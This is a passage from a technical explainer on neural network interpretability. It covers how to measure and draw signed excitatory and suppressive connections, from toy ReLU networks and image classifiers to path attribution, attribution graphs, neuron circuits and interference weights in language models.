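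For a neuron that fires at rest, the least activating images are informative because the rest of the brain can detect the drop in firing. A drawing of the neuron should centre the colour scale on its resting rate. The same would apply to an artificial unit whose activation function lets useful negative values through. For ReLU units, Hamblin and colleagues' argument holds.

### Checking that the contributions add up

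Before splitting a target's value into excitation and suppression, it makes sense to check that the contributions add up to that value. Hamblin and colleagues found that batch normalisation can prevent them from adding up.

The failure can produce a misleading picture. Suppose batch normalisation left R's weights unchanged but added a constant of 3. R's contributions would still be +2 and −4, but its pre-activation would be +1, so it would be active. A map of the contributions would omit the constant and show twice as much suppression as excitation for an active unit.

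One can give the constant its own bar, in a neutral colour, so that the bars again add up to the tick. A deep network may have many such constants between the chosen source layer and the target. Their combined effect is the target's value minus the sum of the contributions. A large remainder is a sign that the map explains only part of what happened.

### Maximally tense images

As an alternative to the least activating images, Hamblin and colleagues propose looking for suppression in maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. Because the inhibition in these images opposes strong excitation, it can determine whether the unit responds.

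Tension requires both excitation and suppression, so it can be measured by the smaller of the two totals, ignoring sign. P, with +5 and −2, scores 2, while a unit with +7 and no suppression scores 0. Adding the sizes of the totals would give both units 7. Using the smaller total, the upside-down car scores 0, the office block 3 and the jumble 5. The car itself also scores 0, since nothing in it suppresses the detector.

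Tension and activation are separate properties. P is active and R is silent, but the smaller total is 2 for both. A collection of tense images can therefore include some on which the unit responds despite the suppression and others on which the suppression keeps it silent.

Hamblin and colleagues draw a tense image in two ways. The first is a map laid over the photograph, with red and blue for the two signs and green where they overlap. They normalise the colours across images, so a faint patch means the same on every photograph. Green is needed because different channels can have opposite effects from the same position. If one channel adds 5 from a certain spot and another subtracts 5, a map of net effects would leave the spot white, hiding both effects.

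A map shows where excitation and suppression come from, but not which visible features cause them. In a green area, the reader can't tell which feature excites the unit and which suppresses it. The second way of drawing the image, which Hamblin and colleagues call attribution inversion, addresses this. Ordinary inversion starts with a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels until the network's internal response resembles its response to the original photograph. Attribution inversion produces two reconstructions, one from the exciting part of the response and one from the inhibiting part.

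Applied to R, this would give an exciting image of what B and C detect and an inhibiting image of what A detects. For Q, A would move to the exciting image and B to the inhibiting one, even though the photograph and the activations would be the same. Because the split depends on the target, each pair of reconstructions needs a label naming the target.

These reconstructions should be read with some care, because the computer generates them to match a pattern of numbers, and two quite different images can match it about equally well. They are best used with the map. The reconstruction suggests what the inhibiting feature looks like, and the map shows where in the photograph to look for it.

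### The attribution atlas

Both drawings cover a single image, but a unit may have several kinds of suppressor. Hamblin and colleagues' attribution atlas gives an overview of the different ways images can excite or inhibit one unit.

Such an overview needs the separate contributions as well as the totals. On the original image, R receives −4 from A, +1 from B and +1 from C. On an image where A is 4, B is 0 and C is 2, R receives −4 from A, nothing from B and +2 from C. The bars for R would be +2 and −4 on both images, although the excitation comes from B and C on the first and only from C on the second. Arranging images by their individual contributions can put these two in different places.

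For the car detector, an atlas could separate images in which windows below suppress the detector from images in which wheels above suppress it. This would help because lists of top images tend to fill up with near copies of the most common case. But an atlas flattens many dimensions into two, so distances between far-apart regions mean little, and a boundary on the page may not match one in the network. An atlas is a good way to find kinds of suppression to examine, but each one still has to be confirmed on individual images.

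### When suppression has no function

A tense image shows that some features suppress a unit, but the suppression may be accidental. Hamblin and colleagues found that superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, produces the same pattern of opposing contributions. They explored this with two toy models, one of superposition and one of XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

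Suppose a layer has only two units but has to store three features. The best arrangement is to give each feature its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120° apart. Each later unit reads out one feature by measuring how far the layer's activations point in that feature's direction. If feature 1 is present with a strength of 1, it adds 1 to its own readout. If feature 2 is also present with a strength of 1, it suppresses that readout by 0.5, because directions 120° apart have an overlap of −0.5. The readout falls to 0.5, although feature 1 is as strong as before.

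A drawing would accurately show feature 2 suppressing the detector for feature 1, since the contribution is −0.5. But the suppression is an error that comes with saving space in the network.

XOR can be built from two inputs that each add 1 to the output and a hidden unit that subtracts 2 when both inputs are on. The network needs this suppression, because without it the output would be 2 instead of the correct 0 when both inputs are on. In the superposition example, by contrast, removing the interference would correct the readout from 0.5 to 1.

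| Case | Excitation | Suppression | Result | Result without suppression | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, features 1 and 2 present | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, both inputs on | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The red and blue bars alone don't distinguish these cases. The last column does, but in a hidden layer nobody knows the correct value in advance.

According to *Zoom In*, the layer after InceptionV1's car detector has no comparable detector. The network instead spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. This saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph. A blue line from one of those channels to a later unit could mean that the dog feature suppresses the unit, that the car feature does, or that one of them merely happens to share the channel. If two connected channels have five meanings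 each, the single line between them stands for 25 connections.

Searching for the most tense images may even make this worse. Superposition works because the overlapping features rarely occur together. When they do, as in a photograph of a dog in a car, they produce both strong excitation and strong interference. The most tense images could therefore contain more accidental suppression than a random sample would. Researchers have since measured such unhelpful connections in a trained language model.

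A weight diagram can help somewhat in telling real suppression from interference. Each car part suppresses the car detector in positions where a car wouldn't have that part, and interference wouldn't be expected to follow this pattern. Such a pattern is still only circumstantial evidence, and it is harder to find in later layers, where position matters less and the features are more abstract.

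## When effects cancel or reverse in later layers

A unit that excites the next layer doesn't necessarily support the network's answer. The unit it excites may lower the output, as Q does in the small network, or its signal may reach the output by several routes whose effects offset one another.

### The value of each route

A source's contribution to the output along one route is its activation multiplied by every weight along that route. If a unit on the route is off, the contribution is zero, because that unit passes nothing on.

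| Route to the output | Effect on the middle unit | Weight into the output | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A through P | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| A through Q | +4 | −1 | −4 |
| B through P | +4 | +2 | +8 |
| B through Q | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| C through P | +1 | +2 | +2 |

All other routes are zero on this image, and the five values add up to the output of 4. A's total of −8 is the score it gets when each target is weighted by its gradient to the output. The routes show that half of this total comes from A suppressing P and half from A exciting Q.

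B's route through Q is positive because it crosses two negative weights. Without B, Q would be 4 instead of 2 and would subtract 4 from the output instead of 2. In a drawing of the first two layers, the line from B to Q is correctly blue, but a reader who takes blue to mean "against the answer" will wrongly conclude that B lowers the output through Q.

The same rule applies to longer routes. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that a unit's pre-activation in a ReLU network is the sum of such products over all routes that pass through no inactive units, if each bias counts as an extra starting point. You can therefore infer little about a long route's effect from its first connection. If 40% of the weights were negative and their signs were independent, a route that began with an excitatory connection and crossed three more would be positive 50.4% of the time. Training doesn't set signs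 independently, so real routes may be more predictable than this, but that would need checking.

Neuroscientists call the suppression of a suppressor disinhibition. *Preserving inhibition with a disinhibitory microcircuit in the retina* (Chen, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the rule of signs fails. Starburst cells inhibit one another as well as a ganglion cell that signals the direction of movement. In mice whose starburst cells could not receive inhibition, the ganglion cell received less inhibition when a bar moved across a flickering background, although the rule implies it should have received more. The flicker had kept the starburst cells active just before the bar arrived, which temporarily weakened their synapses onto the ganglion cell. An image classifier doesn't have this particular problem, because its weights stay the same while it processes a photograph.

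### Expanded weights

As a shortcut for units more than one layer apart, *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weight matrices between them and calls the result expanded weights. In practice, it computes these by taking gradients through the model after removing each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. Expanded weights don't depend on any image.

In the small network, A's expanded weight to the output is

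(−0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 2) = −4

B's expanded weight is +6 and C's is +4. The signs match those of the true totals, but the sizes don't. Multiplied by the activations, the expanded weights give −16, +12 and +4, which add up to 0 instead of 4. The sum is off because the expanded weights include paths through R, which is off on this image and contributes nothing. Half of A's −16 runs through R.

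Expanded weights work well when the units in between mostly add up evidence of one kind, as they do for the black-and-white centre detector. A list of that detector's strongest sources doesn't show what they do jointly. The expanded weights go back one layer further, and the eighteen largest show that together the sources detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights are also useful for skipping a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses many channels into a few. Channels in a bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things, so a direct link between the wider layers on either side is easier to interpret.

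Boundary detectors are where expanded weights fail. These respond to a border between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They do this by combining detectors that each prefer one direction. A simplified version has three units:

first detector = ReLU(left − right)

second detector = ReLU(right − left)

boundary detector = first + second

Here "left" and "right" are the activations of a fine-texture channel on the two sides. The expanded weight from the left side is the sum of +1 through the first detector and −1 through the second, which is zero. The weight from the right side is also zero. But if the left side is 3 and the right side is 0, the boundary detector's activation is 3. The fine-texture channel excites or suppresses the boundary detector depending on the image, and these effects cancel in the expanded weights. The article shows this for a real channel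 in GoogLeNet. The channel strongly influences the intermediate detectors, but almost none of that influence appears in its expanded weights to the boundary detector.

The article suggests three remedies: finding the largest gradient that any image could produce between the two units, taking the gradient on a particular image, or factorising the gradients from many images into typical cases. In the simplified version, the largest gradient from the left side is +1. On an image with fine texture on the left, the gradients are +1 from the left and −1 from the right, and on the mirror image the signs are reversed. Factorising would separate these two cases, whereas a plain average over both kinds of image would again give zero.

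An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of language models, warns that expanded weights can also be large between components that never interact on real data. So neither a zero nor a large expanded weight shows whether one unit affects another. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, Dooms and colleagues argue that activation functions such as ReLU obscure how weights relate inputs to outputs. They propose bilinear layers instead, which multiply two weighted sums together without a ReLU. These layers may make future networks easier to interpret, but they don't help with interpreting an existing classifier.

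### Complete Path Contribution

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the routes separate. Their method, Complete Path Contribution, applies the idea of integrated gradients to whole paths from an input to the output. For a path from pixel x through units h₁ and h₂ to output y,

contribution = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ (∂h₁/∂x) × (∂h₂/∂h₁) × (∂y/∂h₂) dα

where x′ is the pixel's baseline value and α runs from 0 at the baseline image to 1 at the actual one. In a ReLU network, each gradient is the connecting weight while the receiving unit is on and zero while it is off. The contribution is therefore the change in the pixel, times the product of the weights, times the share of the way from baseline to image on which every unit along the path is on. With A, B and C as the inputs and a baseline of zero, this gives exactly the values in the table of routes.

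The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Paths also add up at every intermediate level. The contributions of the paths through a unit sum to its conductance, and those of the paths through a channel sum to the contribution that Melander and colleagues measure with CODEC. Researchers can therefore compare the amount of cancellation among units, connections and paths on one scale.

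Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already used an equivalent definition in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* to study how a recurrent language model chooses between "run" and "runs". One main path carried most of the subject's influence on the verb. If the subject was "boys" and the word "tree" came before the verb, "tree" pushed the model towards "runs" along a similar path of its own, without weakening the path from "boys". The model chose the wrong verb if the push from "tree" was stronger. Adding up the two influences would show a weak preference for "run" and hide the fact that the two words pushed in opposite directions.

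Liu and colleagues add the accounting at every level and a way to find the strongest paths without listing them all. For each partial path, their search calculates an upper limit, which is the largest contribution, ignoring sign, that any continuation could reach. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit. In the small network, the limits are 8 for B, 4 for A and 2 for C. The search extends B first and finds the path worth +8, which must be the strongest because no other path can exceed it. It then extends A and finds two paths worth −4 each, which completes the top three without extending C.

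On a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 units, which has about 10²⁸ paths, the search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. However, memory use reached 80 GB, more than twice what the machine had, and the search is not guaranteed to stay fast on deeper networks. A simpler approach would follow only the most important units in each layer. On a smaller network, Liu and colleagues had to go through about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted before this approach recovered the same top paths. It can miss a very strong path that runs through a unit with a small total.

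### Units that look unimportant

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the function d = a + b − ab. Two inputs, a and b, reach the output d directly and also through a unit c, which computes their product. If each input is either 0 or 2, d is 2 when exactly one input is 2, and 0 otherwise.

When both inputs are on, a and b each contribute +2 directly and −2 through c, for a total of zero. A map of the inputs' total contributions would therefore be blank, even though the paths carry two excitatory effects and two suppressive ones of equal size.

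One example comes from a trained network that reads handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 units. One unit in the first layer is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3". On images of other digits, the same unit consistently lowers that score. The effect on 3s could be missing because the unit's signal dies out in later layers, or because strong positive and negative signals cancel. The unit has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to the score, and their positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the unit has a big net effect, so the signals cancel. The result held with black, grey, white and average images as baselines.

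Liu and colleagues chose this unit because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution, so it can't show how common cancellation is. To measure that, they examined every first-layer unit, with each digit as the input and each digit's score as the output. They added up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring sign, and divided by the size of the net effect. This ratio was about three times as large for paths as for the unit's direct connections to the next layer, and it was similar in three networks trained from different random starting points. Some increase is unavoidable, since splitting a total into finer parts can never reduce their summed sizes. But a threefold increase is large enough to mean that even separate totals for each connection hide much of the conflict between opposing effects in later layers. It is unknown how far this applies to large classifiers.

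Cancellation also makes quick estimates unreliable. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a gradient-based estimate of how a language model's output changes when a component's activation is replaced. Suppose a component's direct effect is +100 and its effect through later layers is −90, for a total of +10. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −99, the estimated total is only +1, and a component that matters drops far down the ranking.

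Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so some estimates leave out the opposing effect, and then averages the sizes of the estimates. This found several components that the plain estimate had missed. In two of the three most striking cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect routes. Because GradDrop averages sizes, it can find components that deserve attention but can't show whether they excite or suppress anything.

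### Attention heads in a vision transformer

The largest image classifier Liu and colleagues applied their method to is the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Its layers are grouped into blocks, each with twelve attention heads that move information between patches of the image. Every block adds its results to the residual stream, a channel that runs through the whole network. A signal can pass through a head or bypass the heads along this stream. Liu and colleagues picked two blocks at a time and sorted the paths by whether they passed through a head in both blocks, one, or neither.

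They did this for four labels, with 50 photographs of each. For "pill bottle", with blocks 3 and 9, most of the contribution came from paths that used a head in one block and the residual stream in the other. Paths through two heads contributed little in total. With blocks 1 and 5, the same was true for all four labels, again because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The contributions from pairs of heads also varied between photographs, and some reversed sign even among photographs with the same label.

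This shows that opposing paths also occur outside small digit-reading networks, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the digit network. A head is a large group of computations, so each of these "paths" is already a sum over many finer ones. Liu and colleagues also don't claim to know what the patterns mean.

### Whether a path has a fixed sign

From cases like these, Liu and colleagues conclude that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths, not units. They are right about units, since A excites Q and suppresses P, and the digit network's unit raises and lowers the same score at once. Between adjacent layers, a path is a single connection, so their claim extends what is already true of A, B and C to longer paths.

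A path's own sign is most reliable when the path runs through single ReLU units. The weights then determine the sign, and the image affects only how much the path contributes, if anything. The one exception is when the starting value falls below its baseline, which reverses the sign. Liu and colleagues saw this when they replaced the black baseline with a grey or average image. On a few images, the unit's activation lay between its values on the two baselines, so nearly all of its paths changed sign together.

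The signs of paths through groups of units are less stable, as with the attention heads. When Liu and colleagues summed the paths between channels over all positions in the model of the mouse retina, some also switched between excitation and inhibition over time. The sign of such a path applies to a particular image or moment.

Multiplication causes a deeper difficulty. In a + b − ab, turning a on raises the output from 0 to 2 if b is off, and lowers it from 2 to 0 if b is on. The total of zero for a is the average of +2 and −2, and neither situation has an effect of zero. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence on the rest of the network as an interaction:

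interaction = (output with both on) − (with a only) − (with b only) + (with neither)

Here the interaction is 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4, the difference between the two effects of a. They prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers behave linearly over the relevant range, and that it tends to be small if the two inputs are similar. In language models, they ranked attention heads by their effect with the rest of the model in one state and then in the other. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task where the inputs differed by a single word, but at only 0.10 in a larger model on a task where the inputs differed more.

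Path contributions are thus best read as averages over the possible states of the rest of the network. In the digit network, when Liu and colleagues switched all of the unit's positive paths to their baseline together, and then all of its negative ones, the output changed by close to the totals these averages predicted.

### How many paths a reader would need

Liu and colleagues describe paths as a sparser account of the network than units because a smaller fraction of them explains the same share of the output. In a digit network with three hidden layers of 128 units and more than a billion paths, half of the output can be accounted for by under 0.1% of the paths, about 1% of the connections between two layers, or almost 10% of the units in a layer. The order is reversed in absolute numbers. Ten per cent of a layer is 13 units, and 1% of the connections between two hidden layers is about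 160, but 0.1% of the paths is up to 1.6 million, which is too many for anyone to read.

Larger networks also have a storage problem. Storing the gradients between just two layers of GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards, would take 2.5 terabytes. Grouping the paths by channel or by head makes the amount of data manageable, but each group then shows only a net effect, which can hide the cancellation that the paths were meant to reveal.

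A sensible compromise is to split only the units whose totals look suspicious, such as a very active unit with almost no effect. Liu and colleagues draw all 16,384 paths of their digit unit as a grid of coloured cells, with a row for each unit in the second hidden layer and a column for each unit in the third. If a row has strong red and blue cells that add up to nearly zero, the effects cancel. A uniformly pale row means the unit barely passes the signal on.

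## Signed connections in language models

In the small network, A's signal can reach the output only through P, Q and R. But language models are transformers, in which every layer's output stays available to all later layers. A neuron in layer 3 can excite or suppress a neuron in layer 20 directly, so "the next layer" has to mean any later part of the model that receives the neuron's signal.

### The residual stream

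A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. A final matrix turns the stream into a logit for every token that could come next. There are two kinds of layers. Attention layers copy information between the streams of different tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time and contain neurons much like those in an image classifier.

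*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights. It writes to the stream by multiplying its own results by a matrix of output weights and adding the product to the stream. A signal stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Some neurons have output weights that are nearly the negative of their input weights, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neurons remove old information. In a drawing, such a neuron could look like a strong suppressor of many targets when it may only be freeing space in the stream.

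The individual numbers in the residual stream make poor units for a diagram because they have no fixed meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. It is better to draw lines from neuron to neuron and leave the stream out.

### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues find the weight of such a line by multiplying the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights. They call the results virtual weights. For one source and one target, this means multiplying the two lists of weights entry by entry and adding up the products.

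Suppose A, B and C write to a stream of only two numbers, and P, Q and R read from it. The weights in brackets show what each source writes and what each target reads.

| Virtual weight | from A, writes (1, 0) | from B, writes (0, 1) | from C, writes (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to P**, reads (−0.5, 2) | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **to Q**, reads (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **to R**, reads (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

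A's virtual weight to P, for example, is (−0.5 × 1) + (2 × 0) = −0.5. Multiplying a virtual weight by the source's activation gives a signed contribution, so A still contributes −2 to P, +4 to Q and −4 to R.

Seven of the nine weights are the same as in the original network. But C's weight to P is 1.5 instead of 1, and its weight to R is −0.5 instead of +1, so C now suppresses R instead of exciting it. A stream of two numbers can't carry all nine weights correctly, so correcting both errors with different output weights for C would give C a weight of about −1.14 to Q, where it should have none.

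The same shortage is much greater in real models. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers, and just as many have yet to read from it.

### Attention and normalisation

A virtual weight through the stream alone is the same for every text, but its effect isn't. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. This divides all the contributions to a target by the same positive number, which depends on the text. A contribution of −4 might become −2 because other units have made the stream larger, but it can't become positive. (Some versions also subtract the average, a fixed linear step that one can merge into the weights.)

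Attention can change the sign of a connection. An attention layer has several heads, and each head copies information from the current token and earlier ones in proportion to shares that add up to 1. The head's fixed matrices determine what it copies and where in the stream it writes the copy, but the shares depend on the text.

Suppose a source with an activation of 3 reaches a target at the same token by two routes. The direct route has a weight of +0.5. The other runs through a head and has a weight of −2 times the share of attention the head gives to that token. If the share is 40%, the total weight is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the source contributes −0.9. If the share is 10%, the total is +0.3 and the source contributes +0.9. The source's activation and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

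A source can also change the attention shares themselves. These add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace these effects as well. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Alice". GPT-2 small has heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it. The first "Bob" kept strong credit for promoting its own name, but the second lost it. This difference did not appear in control sentences with three different names. Chen, van Stein and Plaat point out that an earlier method couldn't show this because its unsigned scores give suppression the same sign as promotion.

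### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as do the GoogLeNet dog channels that also carry information about cars. This makes a signed line between two such neurons hard to interpret.

One response is to replace the neurons with a transcoder, a network that learns to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input. It has many more units than the layer, but very few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features because each one tends to respond to something recognisable. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30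 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The replacement is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, swapping the neurons for features preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in, and freeze the attention shares and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt. It also makes each feature's pre-activation a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

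edge from source to target = source activation × virtual weight on this prompt

The virtual weight sums every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes paths through other features, which have their own edges. The edge is therefore the same measure as weight × activation in the small network, taken before the activation function with a baseline of zero. An attribution graph shows these edges, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the logits.

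A negative edge means that the source lowered the target's pre-activation on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the beginning of a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it gave "basketball" a 65% probability of coming next. In the graph, features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. The negative edges also support the model's answer, because the model turns its logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of the others.

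Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the logits. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each target so that they add up to 1. The shares for P would be 2/7 from A, 4/7 from B and 1/7 from C, so a suppressor gets the same share as an equally strong exciter. They also mention the option of setting negative edges to zero, which would remove A's suppression of P from the ranking. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

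That can still leave tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, and generally want the members of a group to affect later features with the same sign. Otherwise, a group could contain both A and B, whose opposite effects on Q partly cancel.

Cross-layer features also simplify the graph, which can mislead readers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each exciting the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but if the original model passes the signal along step by step, a single line in the graph stands for several excitatory connections. The seven-step version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features exciting one another in turn, which the shorter graph couldn't show.

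### Suppression that the graph leaves out

An attribution graph includes only active features. In the small network, it would leave out R and therefore A's contribution of −4. The graph shows suppression only when the suppressed feature remains active.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so the graph shows neither these features nor what turned them off. But explaining why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know requires finding out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

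This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Adding every inactive feature isn't practical because there are tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if a single active feature were removed. R would qualify, since removing A raises it from 0 to 2, but a target with two suppressors, each strong enough to keep it inactive alone, would not.

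Freezing the attention shares also hides suppression that works by drawing attention away from a token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the attribution graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. If a feature had helped by drawing attention away from the wrong answers, no edge would have shown it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention shares to attribution graphs.

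### Circuits made of neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and they may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether the model chose the right verb form in phrases such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". To evaluate a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

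About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it. Two choices made the circuits this small. First, Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations instead of the numbers that the MLP layer adds to the stream. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which they argue made neurons look worse than they are. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes the attention shares, the normalisation and part of the activation function, then calculates gradient × activation in a single backward pass. With both changes, the neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues didn't compare them directly with cross-layer transcoders on the same model.

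The sign of a link in these circuits needs care. Arora and colleagues first calculate a source's effect on a target, then convert it into a share of the output:

flow = effect on the target ÷ target's activation × target's contribution to the output

In the small network, A's effect on Q is +4, Q's activation is 2 and Q contributes −2 to the output, so the flow is 4 ÷ 2 × −2 = −4. The link is negative even though A excites Q, because Q lowers the output. The colours in a figure that shows flows should therefore be labelled as effects on the output.

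Arora and colleagues also compared direct effects with total effects, which include routes through other neurons. Links chosen by direct effect gave more faithful circuits, preserving over 80% of the model's preference. But preserving that much took about 100,000 links, so a circuit with few neurons can still have far too many links to draw.

They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched the steps that researchers using cross-layer transcoders had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role. But the selection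 rule keeps only neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the summed top five logits, so it would exclude any neuron with a negative contribution, no matter how strong.

### Models trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else set to its average. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally accurately.

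One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues draw all 12 of its nodes and all 9 connections, with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue. An early MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Since a negative activation reverses the effect of a weight, the same connections can favour either kind of closing mark.

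A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because longer text dilutes the average. The full model did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for a wiring diagram than the diagram looking sensible.

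These diagrams are far more complete than the neuron circuits in Llama, but they describe small models on much simpler tasks. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely to match the best ordinary ones. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day. They have tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing one, but the results are only preliminary. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) report in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a later study found small circuits in sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

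### Interference weights

In the example with a stream of two numbers, C's weight of −0.5 to R serves no purpose and exists only because C shares the stream with A and B. Researchers call a weight that links two meaningful units but is useless or harmful an interference weight. Overlapping activations can cause accidental suppression, as with the three features 120° apart, and if features overlap, the weights between them must overlap too.

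*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of interference. The first compares each weight with the one the model would have if it had enough room. C's weight to P would then be a useful weight of 1 plus 0.5 of interference. The second removes the whole weight and counts it as interference if the model's errors don't increase. Under this definition, C's weight to P could count as useful even though it is too large.

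Olah and colleagues' first toy model is trained to pass 100 features through a stream of 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. They trained the model twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that appears in only one of two separately trained models may therefore be interference.

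A second toy model had to learn a more complicated set of connections among 128 features, through a stream of 16 numbers. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and they ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary experiments.

Another of their experiments, more relevant to suppression, used two sets of 100 features, and only one set could be active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a bad connection between features that never occur together does no damage, so training does little to remove it. In a drawing, a pair with such a large negative weight would have one of the thickest blue lines, although neither feature ever suppresses the other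 in practice.

An obvious remedy is to give less weight to connections between features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues use this formula:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (source activation × target activation) ÷ average target activation

For a feature that makes the model name a game, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But if A always keeps R off, the product of their activations is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The formula therefore gives the same result for a source that always suppresses its target as for one that just never occurs in the same contexts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula handles inhibition badly.

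### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a real but very small language model. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and it was trained on English text and computer code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

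They then scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when they remove it, so a weight with negative helpfulness does harm. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a token that the model gives a probability of p,

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p(1 − p)

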